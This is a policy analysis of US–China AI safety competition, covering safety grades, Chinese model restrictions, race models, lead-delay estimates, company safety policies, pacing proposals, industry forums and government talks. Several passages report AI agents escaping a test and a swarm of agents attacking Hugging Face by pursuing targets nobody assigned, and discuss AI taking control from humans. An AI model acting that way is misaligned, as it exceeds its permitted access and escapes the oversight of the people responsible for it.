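The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) offers a comparison between the countries, because its reviewers apply the same 37 indicators to all nine companies they grade. Its five American and three Chinese companies received these grades:

| Company | Overall, winter 2025 | Overall, summer 2026 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Information sharing |
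|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | B− | B+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | C | B− |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | C | B− |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | D− | D+ |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F | C− | D |
| Alibaba | D− | D− | F | C− | D |
| xAI | D | F | D− | F | D |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | D− | D− |

American companies average 1.78 points and Chinese companies 0.74, on a scale where an A is worth 4, but the two groups overlap. Z.ai and Alibaba both scored higher than xAI overall, and they also beat Meta on current harms. That category includes standard safety benchmarks, user privacy and the labelling of AI-made content, which are subject to requirements under Chinese law or the AIIA commitments.

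All three Chinese companies failed on risk assessment, which covers tests for dangerous capabilities and evaluations by outsiders before release. The pattern is consistent with the AIIA commitments, which have detailed clauses on data security but do not cover severe threats. The commitments may not have caused this pattern, because companies had other reasons to obey Chinese law and none of the three had to publish its tests.

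These grades also depend on public disclosure, so a company that did the same safety work without describing it would probably get a lower grade. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the institute's survey, and none of the three immediately responded to requests for comment on the previous edition. The reviewers credited Z.ai with some useful preparations for incidents. They also said Alibaba was more open than its peers about its models' tendency to behave in unintended ways, and noted that both its Qwen team and its security team work on safety.

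The reviewers' harshest criticism was that leaving long-term safety entirely to the government amounts to "complete passivity". This is somewhat unfair to the companies, because Chinese officials take part even in voluntary pledges, and a developer can reasonably wait for instructions if they are coming. But China has not yet told developers which dangerous capabilities to test for or when to stop, so deferring to the government currently leaves nobody responsible for those decisions.

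### Restraint since the summer of 2026

Several Chinese developers have taken visible precautions since the institute finished collecting its evidence. Z.ai carried out security reviews and warned organisations about vulnerabilities in their systems before it released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, according to Ding and Anderson in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*. The warnings gave defenders time to fix the vulnerabilities before attackers could run the model on their own machines.

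Moonshot made a larger change to Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and from its reinforcement learning exercises, in which a model improves by trial and error. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the restrictions. The Straits Times' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* reports these scores and notes that nobody has independently verified them.

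If the scores are success rates, the restrictions doubled the model's failure rate from 9.5% to 19%, but it could still do about four tasks in five. It also still outperformed the previous Kimi model. Colville's *Closing in on Mythos 5* puts it only a few points below Anthropic's model on an important cybersecurity benchmark. Despite the restrictions, the model Moonshot offered for download was therefore more dangerous in this respect than the one it replaced.

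Moonshot also stated the principle that it aims not to release open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is the nearest any of these companies has come to a public red line, but it depends on what competitors have built. Whenever a competitor builds a more capable model, even one it never releases to the public, Moonshot can release stronger weights without breaking its rule. A Seoul threshold depends instead on how much harm a model could do.

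Alibaba and Tencent have also restricted their models. Ding and Anderson report that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and that Alibaba launched its newest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights. Alibaba also had a commercial reason to do this, since customers who can't download a model have to pay for access to it.

The AIIA commitments do not explain these decisions well. Alibaba, Tencent and Z.ai signed them, but so did companies that have announced nothing similar, and Moonshot was not among the first signatories. The timing suggests government pressure instead. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* explains that the export controls China proposed on 16 October would ban exports of AI systems with high success rates at generating malicious code, escaping from test environments or copying themselves.

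The draft can't fully explain why Moonshot filtered its training data. Moonshot announced its model only eight days after the draft, and a company has to filter data before training on it. Either Moonshot knew what officials were planning or it had its own reasons to worry. Attacks by American AI agents over the summer had shown every developer what could go wrong.

Government pressure would also explain why the precautions focus so heavily on hacking. Colville lists four categories of AI technology that the draft prohibits, and none mentions biological weapons. Mint reports that researchers got Kimi models to explain how to carry out assassinations and produce biological weapons, and that Moonshot responded with a review. Removing hacking material from the training data would not prevent those answers.

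ByteDance is the main exception. In October its AI research unit, Seed, created a department for alignment and preparedness, whose work includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Its leader, Yan Lin, reports directly to the head of Seed. Lianhe Zaobao's *字节跳动设立AI安全与对齐部门 防范AI代理风险* says the department will write rules for how models should behave, build safety tests and work with outside evaluators. Staff from the existing responsible-AI team and part of the chat team are moving into it.

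ByteDance's Seed plans to hire ten researchers for its safety department and give the department computing resources comparable to those of the teams that build its frontier models, according to The News International's *China's ByteDance makes major AI safety push with global hiring drive*. The promised computing power may matter more than the hires, because testing a large model thoroughly takes a lot of it and safety staff often have to compete with other teams for chips.

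Chinese media described ByteDance's department as the first of its kind at a Chinese frontier lab. Other developers had mostly placed safety work within general security and compliance. The AIIA signatories had promised specialised safety teams 22 months earlier, though a compliance office may satisfy the wording of that pledge. If the media description is accurate, ByteDance was the first of the seven leading signatories to give safety work a separate department with direct access to the person in charge of building the models.

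## How competition from the other country affects restraint at home

A developer that holds back a model while foreign competitors release theirs may lose customers or staff, or its country may lose its technical lead. This risk is the basis of the argument against restraint in only one country. If American developers agreed to delay their models or add safeguards and Chinese developers did not, customers and researchers would move to Chinese companies, or China would gain a military or political advantage. The American companies would then press to loosen the agreement. The same argument applies with the countries reversed.

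No one has tested how many customers would move. ChinaTalk expects a slowdown in US AI to cost American companies revenue, but doubts that all of it would go to Chinese ones (*If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*).

The threat of foreign competition can loosen rules before companies lose any customers, and American companies already cite Chinese competition when arguing against restrictions. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Facebook (now Meta), told the US Senate that restricting American work in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind China, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The investor Marc Andreessen, in an essay opposing AI safety regulation, called Chinese dominance the greatest single risk of AI. Some people who make this argument surely believe it, but it also helps companies that want government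 contracts or lighter regulation.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models why developers might neglect safety even though all of them want to avoid a disaster. In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

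A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. The teams do not care who wins if e is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1. When the parameter μ is large, ability matters more than cutting corners.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning in place of a rival is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk, at an expected cost of ε/n. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the cost, which gives:

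s = μ / (en)

If μ is at least as large as en, they choose complete safety. Otherwise, more teams or more enmity mean less safety.

The paper also derives the risk when each team knows its own capability and when every team knows everyone's. With μ = 2 and e = 1, its formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all of them |
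|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 14 | 86% | 87% | 87% |

The United States has five leading developers, and the two countries together have fourteen. These percentages are not forecasts, because nobody can measure μ or e for real companies.

In the model, knowledge is dangerous because the leader learns how close the second team is. If the leader has safety level s and a capability lead of Δ, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety below s − Δ. That is not worth doing if s − Δ is no more than s(1 − e), the value the second team puts on letting the leader win. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of up to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake it, so it takes more risks when its lead is small.

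Both patterns in the table have exceptions. If teams know only their own capability and μ is large, adding teams lowers the risk, because only weak teams cut corners on safety and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals. If enmity and μ are both low, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own.

Firms that regulate themselves need information about each other's safety practices. This is compatible with the danger of knowledge in the model, because the harmful information there concerns capability. The teams in the model also can't make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy makes it harder to build the trust that an agreement would need.

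In the paper's model, each team has the same enmity toward every other team, but an American developer might much rather lose to another American company than to a Chinese one. For two blocs of equal size, the formula for s still works if e is a team's average enmity toward its rivals. In an invented example with μ = 2, each country has two teams. Each team has an enmity of 0.4 toward the other team at home and 1 toward both teams abroad, an average of 0.8. With all four racing, s is 2 / (0.8 × 4) = 0.625, so the risk of disaster is 37.5%. If the enmity were 0.4 toward everyone, all four teams would choose complete safety, so the whole risk in this example comes from the added hostility between countries.

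The model simplifies a lot by assuming a single race in which only the winner can cause a disaster and one team's progress never helps another. In practice, developers keep releasing new AI systems, any developer can have an accident, and Chinese developers learn from American releases.

### How much delay a lead can buy

That learning affects how long a leader can afford to wait. Suppose the leader is g months ahead and stops for d months. A follower that works independently gains d months on it. A follower that learns from the leader's releases also slows down, by a fraction φ of the delay, and gains only (1 − φ)d. The remaining lead is:

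g − (1 − φ)d

For example, if the lead (g) is four months and the delay is three, the remaining lead is 1 month when φ is 0 and 2.5 months when φ is 0.5. The lead runs out after a delay of g / (1 − φ) months, which is four months in the first case and eight in the second.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for American regulation, puts the American lead at four to eight months and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if American developers stopped completely. These figures imply that φ is between one-third and two-thirds.

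ChinaTalk also argues that Chinese developers depend heavily on American progress. It estimates that they are six or seven months behind American developers and would be 13 or 14 months behind if they could not follow American work. Besides distillation, they benefit from published research, leaked ideas and training data that becomes cheaper after American companies paid full price for it. The estimate starts from a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that the top American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts. There is little evidence on how much of that advantage distillation cancels.

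In practice φ would change during a delay. A follower can keep learning from models that are already out, so φ may start low and rise as there is less left to learn from them. Blocking distillation may widen the American lead, but a Chinese developer that no longer learns from American models will not slow down when American releases stop. If ChinaTalk is right that Anthropic's new protections may have cut the data distillers collect by 90% or more, each month of American delay now shrinks the lead by more than it did before.

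The formula applies to a leader that stops training. A leader that only postpones its releases keeps improving its models privately, so its private lead grows from g to g + φd. In the example with φ = 0.5, the lead customers can see shrinks from 4 months to 2.5, while the private lead grows to 5.5 months.

Delaying releases therefore reduces a country's lead much less than delaying training does, but it protects against fewer dangers. It gives a company time to test a model before outsiders can misuse it, though it does not slow the development of models that could do harm from inside the company. OpenAI's models did such harm in July 2026, when a swarm of its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

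The formula also leaves out theft. The AI Futures Project says American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, so China could obtain a new ability soon after they develop it. Developers that spent a pause improving their security might end up further ahead than if they had kept racing.

### Safety policies that depend on competitors

Some developers account for foreign and domestic competition in their own rules. Anthropic used to promise to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous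 AI development*.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought. Karnofsky (2026), who pushed for the change from inside the company, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He accepts that Anthropic was responsible for giving a different impression.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It adds that this situation has not yet arisen. Anthropic thus loosened its rule in anticipation of pressure from competitors.

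The policy now contains three promises that depend on what competitors do. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that could either replace all of Anthropic's researchers and engineers at a competitive cost or roughly double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | What a Chinese competitor could change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have a highly capable model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor soon will | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has "a significant lead" | A close follower ends the duty to delay |
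| Strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their safety, delaying if necessary | One secretive company prevents the promise from applying |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay | A good Chinese safeguard could raise Anthropic's standard |

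These clauses do not mention nationality, so a Chinese developer would count as a competitor. It is less clear whether a developer six months behind "will soon" have an equivalent model, and Anthropic would make that judgement itself. Anthropic also argues, in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, that democracies must lead in AI.

The second promise is especially fragile because it depends on strong evidence about every relevant competitor, and Chinese developers publish few safety results. Even if a Chinese company had excellent safeguards, Anthropic might not be able to confirm them. Secrecy in one country could therefore release a company in the other from its promise, even if both companies were careful.

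Foreign competition can also raise safety standards. Anthropic recommends that developers secure the weights of the most capable models against the strongest attackers who are not part of a credible safety regime. Members of the same regime would not have to treat each other as threats, so Chinese developers would be a reason for tighter security until they joined. Anthropic also clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause in any circumstances.

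OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, as revised in April 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of February 2025 states only that whether Google adopts the measures may depend on whether others in the field adopt similar ones.

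Neither of those clauses excludes Chinese developers either. OpenAI's would be the easiest for a Chinese company to trigger, because a dangerous open-weight model can't have safeguards comparable to those of a closed service. OpenAI at least has to justify relaxing its rules, while Google's wording sets no test for doing so. OpenAI's clause may not last, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

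Moonshot's limit on the hacking ability of its open-weight models moves with the frontier, so it would stop rising if American developers paused. An American delay could therefore slow Moonshot's releases even if Moonshot learned nothing from American models. However, the limit covers only hacking and is not a binding promise.

### The September 2026 pacing proposal

In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier developers signed an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to create the technical and political tools for slowing AI development. In its response, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI accepted that the world may need to slow down "at some point in the future".

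Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), calls for a slowdown now in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. His reasons are that AI has begun to speed up the development of the next generation of AI, and that the Hugging Face attack showed that a swarm of agents could pursue targets nobody had given it. He worries that a similar swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

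His plan has three steps. First, each developer would give outside evaluators continuous, employee-like access to check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this at once. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government support where the law makes coordination difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as compliance could be verified.

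Amodei does not want to halt training altogether. The AI Futures Project had suggested in August how a government could slow it. The government could require companies to spend at least 70% of their computing power on serving outside customers and 25% on published safety research, leaving 5% for improving their models. It could also bar them from using any model less than nine months old for AI research.

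In Amodei's plan, China is both a partner and a rival. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he wants Washington to withhold powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' use of data centres abroad. If these measures worked, they would protect the lead that allows the United States to slow down, but they would also give China a reason to distrust the slowdown.

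American responses were mixed. According to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. Altman also pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on outside evaluators, according to the news agency ANI. ETV Bharat reported that Zuckerberg suggested the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns. But one company's voluntary delay does not assure its competitors that they can safely wait too.

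Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance, and called for all parties to work together on AI. Global Times called an AI executive's essay a Cold War playbook full of measures to contain China. The same weekend, a senior Chinese security official accused "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hold back other countries' innovation. The objections, all reported in The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026), are to the demands aimed at China more than to the idea of slowing down.

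Some Chinese scholars already had doubts about Anthropic's motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) examined the company's earlier call, in June, for developers to slow down or pause. It noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for a stock-market listing at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion only days before the call. A general pause would suit a company that is ahead, although that does not make its warnings false.

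President Trump dismissed the efforts to slow AI as a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, whereas Global Times saw them as a plan to preserve the American lead. Each could be right about a different version of the plan, since a long pause without chip controls would favour China, while chip controls without much of a pause would favour the United States.

Events since then have been closer to what Global Times feared. In November the Commerce Department imposed binding restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad, much as Amodei had asked. American developers, by contrast, have made only voluntary commitments, and the accord six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September covers internal controls and outside auditors but not the pace of development.

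### The case for slowing down alone

The American lead gives the United States time to act without China. ChinaTalk concludes that the country could probably regulate AI without an agreement, because a slowdown would shrink its lead but is unlikely to erase it. The AI Futures Project adds that Washington could reverse course if China were about to take over. It also proposes that regulators allow more risk if China speeds up and less if China regulates too. The law would then depend on what competitors do, as Anthropic's policy does.

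American developers also have reasons to slow down that do not depend on China. OpenAI has done so twice without a Chinese company doing the same first. It paused part of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, as Axios reported in August, and Reuters reported in September that the company had shelved the planned October release of a model that had failed internal safety tests. Because American companies earn nearly all the industry's revenue, they would also bear most of the loss if an accident frightened customers away from AI.

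China might also choose to slow down. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin calls it "complete BS" to claim that it wouldn't. China's proposed export controls and the limits that Moonshot and Tencent put on their models' hacking abilities give his view some support. But those measures concern what Chinese companies release or export, and are little evidence of whether the companies would train more slowly.

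Beijing may soon face a harder choice about whether to restrict a Chinese AI model. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, predicted in June that China would have a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos before the end of 2026. The question, posed in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, is whether the government would then license such a model, lock it down or let the company release it. Its decision would be much better evidence about Chinese restraint than either government's statements about the other.

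### The case against

The American lead over China may be too short. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion article in The Cipher Brief, puts it at only two to three months. If the lead is 2.5 months and φ is 0.5, American developers could stop for five months before China caught up.

Even the longer estimates fall short of the extra year or two Amodei wants before AI reaches critical levels of capability. With a six-month lead, the United States would stay ahead after a one-year delay only if φ were above 0.5, and after a two-year delay only if it were above 0.75. The AI Futures Project expects slowing down alone to provide about a year at most, whereas an international agreement could provide years or even decades.

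Even with the extra time, a great deal of danger would remain. The AI Futures Project gives an example with deliberately rough numbers, in which developing AI at full speed carries a 75% chance that AI irreversibly takes control from humans, and regulating American companies while staying ahead of China reduces that chance to about 40%. American restraint cannot prevent a Chinese developer from eventually building the same dangerous model and publishing its weights.

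Politics is a more immediate obstacle to restraint than lost customers. American developers need their government's help to set a common pace, since some forms of coordination could be illegal without it. But the president opposes a slowdown because of China. Foreign competition can therefore prevent a domestic agreement even if no American company would have lost a sale.

The estimates support short delays better than long ones. If the AI Futures Project is right that the lead would last about a year, a six-month halt would use up half of it. Holding back releases for a few months would use up less of the lead and might not reduce the private lead at all. A slowdown of a year or more probably needs Chinese cooperation, and the chip controls that would help the United States slow down alone make that cooperation harder. In the letter *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of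 AI cooperation*, policy adviser Falcucci suggests starting instead from what both countries stand to lose, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they negotiated limits on nuclear weapons.

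## Industry bodies and government talks: the absence of a shared forum

If a long slowdown needs Chinese cooperation, the companies that would have to slow down need somewhere to negotiate it. At present, no standing body has both American and Chinese frontier developers as members who can agree on rules and check on one another.

A shared forum would admit companies from both countries, set rules for them, pass on incident reports, review members' conduct and expel those that break the rules. The threat of expulsion deters members only if they gain something from belonging. For a developer, the most useful benefit is probably early warning of other companies' mistakes.

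### The American bodies

As of June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its admission criteria do not mention nationality. An applicant must show that it can build frontier models or deploy them at scale. It must publicly accept that these models carry risks to public safety and society, and publish guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks. Its safety reviews must be able to delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside evaluations and help fund the Forum's work for at least three years.

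A Chinese developer could apply to join the Forum, but most would struggle to meet the publication requirement. None of the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments has published the framework it promised. The Forum's strict criteria protect it from the early problem of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's programme, whose members did worse than companies outside it. But they also keep out the developers that American companies know least about.

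All of the Forum's members have signed an agreement to share three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. The first is vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data. The second is threats, including who is trying to break into their models and how. The third is "capabilities of concern", such as the ability to act autonomously or to help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Sharing is voluntary, and only member firms receive the information.

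Forum membership already brings practical benefits. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, an analysis of the US–China talks on AI safety, describes how Anthropic and the US National Nuclear Security Administration jointly developed classifiers that flag requests for dangerous nuclear information. Other developers are learning the method through the Forum. Chinese developers can't learn it that way, even though neither government wants a chatbot to help a third party build a nuclear bomb.

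The agreement covers accidents less well. A developer whose own agents escaped from a test, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, could report the escape as a capability of concern, but the agreement lets the company decide whether to do so.

By April 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also using the Forum against Chinese competitors, sharing information to detect distillation that breaks their terms of service, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). This makes the Forum a poor starting point for a joint body, because a Chinese member might learn how the others detect distillation and would have little reason to trust an organisation that was looking for its accounts.

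The other American arrangement is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with the five leading American developers (Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI) and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Associated Press and Forbes reported that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, though Trump called it "morally binding".

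Under the accord, each company answers to its own auditor and board. An auditor may check compliance better than a competitor would, but the other signatories have no part in it, so the accord gives OpenAI no way to find out whether xAI is keeping its promises. A Chinese company is also unlikely to join because of the accord's link to the White House.

### The Chinese bodies

The 17 initial signatories of the AIIA commitments are all Chinese. The alliance has many more members than signatories, so the list does not rule out foreign technology companies as members. But none of the five American developers has signed, and the alliance could not apply the commitments to them.

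CAICT asked the alliance's signatories to send details of their safety teams and test datasets by 15 March 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). CAICT planned to compile the best practices and encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk. Companies therefore report to a government institute, which decides what to pass on, whereas the Frontier Model Forum's members share information with each other directly.

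Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association in Paris in February 2025 as a counterpart to other countries' government AI safety institutes. Concordia AI lists its founders as universities, state-backed laboratories and government-affiliated think tanks, including Tsinghua University, Shanghai AI Lab and CAICT. The list includes no foreign institution and none of the nine leading Chinese developers. The association is meant to represent Chinese expertise abroad, and its authority within China was unclear when it started.

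| Body | Leading developers taking part | Rules | Incident reports | Review of conduct | Expulsion or penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Four American | Admission criteria | Voluntary sharing of threats and weaknesses | Evidence of safety practices at admission | None in the admission criteria |
| White House accord | Five American | Internal controls | Not among the reported terms | Each company's own auditor | No legal force |
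| AIIA commitments | Seven Chinese | Voluntary pledge | Companies report on their safety work to CAICT | CAICT tests some models | None in the pledge |
| China AI Safety and Development Association | None among the listed founders | No binding rules | No known system | Unclear mandate | No known power |

No single body does all five jobs, even within one country. The American companies exchange warnings but do not inspect each other. CAICT tests Chinese models but usually does not publish their names. A joint forum would have to do things internationally that developers in neither country yet do domestically.

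### Legal obstacles

American export law is the clearest legal barrier. In January 2025 the Commerce Department added Zhipu, now Z.ai, to the Entity List on the grounds that the company's AI research helped modernise China's military. Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The listing came before the current dispute over distillation and was made for a different reason.

Americans can still talk to Z.ai and buy from it, but they need a licence to send it goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. Technology can include know-how explained in a meeting. Published information is exempt, so Z.ai could help write a public safety standard. But a competitor that privately told it how a dangerous ability had emerged in training might break the law.

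The US government has solved a similar problem before. After it restricted exports to the Chinese telecoms company Huawei in 2019, American companies became reluctant to take part in technical standards meetings that Huawei attended. In 2020 the Commerce Department exempted some exchanges of technology for standards work, and in 2022 it extended the exemption to exchanges with other restricted companies. The exemption applies only to less sensitive technology, so it would not cover everything a safety forum might discuss, but officials could write another one.

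Removing a company from the list would be simpler. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Chinese contacts asked Graylin and colleagues for this more than for any other gesture of goodwill. Alibaba and Tencent are lobbying against US designations that they consider unjustified. Graylin suggests that Washington conditionally remove a few companies as a trial, because it could reverse the decision. Critics object that this would give those companies real technical help in return for goodwill.

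Chinese law creates another obstacle. Since September 2021, companies that learn of a security flaw in their software have had to report it to the industry ministry within two days, and the rules forbid disclosing unpublished flaws to foreign organisations other than the product's maker. Later that year, an Alibaba Cloud engineer reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to the American foundation behind it. The ministry suspended a cooperation arrangement with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not also promptly reported the flaw to the ministry. These rules may not apply to jailbreaks, but a Chinese developer would want to be sure that they don't before sharing one with Google.

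Whether a shared forum complied with competition law would depend on what it did. An agreement to delay new models would restrict supply, which competition authorities normally try to prevent. Sharing safety information is easier to defend. In 2014 the US antitrust agencies said that companies could usually exchange technical information about cyber threats without breaking the law, provided they did not use the exchange to share prices or business plans. Even so, the Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working with its members' experts and lawyers on the scope of its agreement and on legal protections. A joint body would also have to comply with Chinese competition law. If it expelled a foreign company, that company's government might well see the expulsion as an attack on a competitor.

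### Secrecy and politics

Companies would have reasons to stay quiet even if all of this were legal. A jailbreak that works on one model often works on others, so warning a competitor about one can also give it a way to attack the company's own model. Reporting a new dangerous ability reveals to the competitor how advanced the company's models are. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, that kind of knowledge often makes teams take more risks.

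Trust is low at the political level too. Chinese contacts told Graylin and colleagues that they were willing to cooperate but doubted the United States would honour an agreement. An American company that joined a body with Chinese competitors would have to defend the decision in Washington, where officials have accused some of those competitors of stealing American technology.

One leading Chinese developer, Baidu, once belonged to an American-led body, the Partnership on AI. Amazon, Facebook, Google, DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft set it up in 2016 to work out good practice with researchers and campaigners. Baidu joined in October 2018 as its first Chinese member and had left by June 2020. Wired linked the departure to strained relations between the United States and China.

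The timing fits that explanation. Washington had put several Chinese AI companies on the Entity List in October 2019, though Baidu was not among them. But a company may also leave because it gets little from membership, and Baidu could read the Partnership's research and guidance without being a member. Its membership shows that companies from both countries could legally belong to the same body at that time. It is weaker evidence about a forum that handles confidential incident reports, because membership in one would be more valuable and harder to defend politically.

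### What the governments have agreed

The governments have moved further than the companies. American and Chinese officials held a first dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva talks did not continue after the US administration changed. Asia Society attributes this mainly to the talks being run by diplomats and White House officials, without institutions that had both technical knowledge of frontier models and authority over them.

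Trump and Xi agreed on a new dialogue on AI in Beijing in May 2026. China announced it as a formal outcome of the summit, but Washington had not issued its own statement when Asia Society published its analysis. The first round took place in September as part of the two countries' trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN reports that Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the round.

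Later that month, during Xi's state visit to Washington, the governments agreed to hold another round in November and to set up a communication channel for AI-related incidents. *Urgent* (2026), the announcement by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, calls the talks a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The White House calls them the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

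Bessent gave the fullest account of the agenda on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping humans in command. He also said they would have a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. Sharing good practice on testing could do more for safety than the alerts, because it might prevent an accident. But Bessent only said he expected this to happen, not that the governments had agreed to it.

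A week after his speech, nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The governments also need to decide which incidents should trigger an alert. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. July's attack on Hugging Face would clearly meet Triolo's test but probably not Chan's.

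Triolo also says each government first needs a domestic system that makes its big AI companies report serious incidents. Otherwise officials could learn of an incident too late to warn anyone. California's law on frontier AI requires such reports, but companies send them to a state agency, not to the federal officials who would run the channel.

A June 2026 executive order complicates any agreement on thresholds. It encourages developers to give US agencies up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release, and the agencies use classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models qualify. As Asia Society explains, publishing the thresholds could reveal what the United States knows about offensive hacking. American officials would then be negotiating a common warning level with China while keeping their own level secret.

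The Shenzhen summit on 19 November added little in writing. The Chinese account says the two leaders pledged greater cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports no major breakthrough. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control.

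Bessent then described a more specific agreement between the presidents, that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go beyond the 2024 understanding, which covered only nuclear weapons. However, no written statement released after the talks includes it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The agreement Bessent described also doesn't cover what companies do with civilian models.

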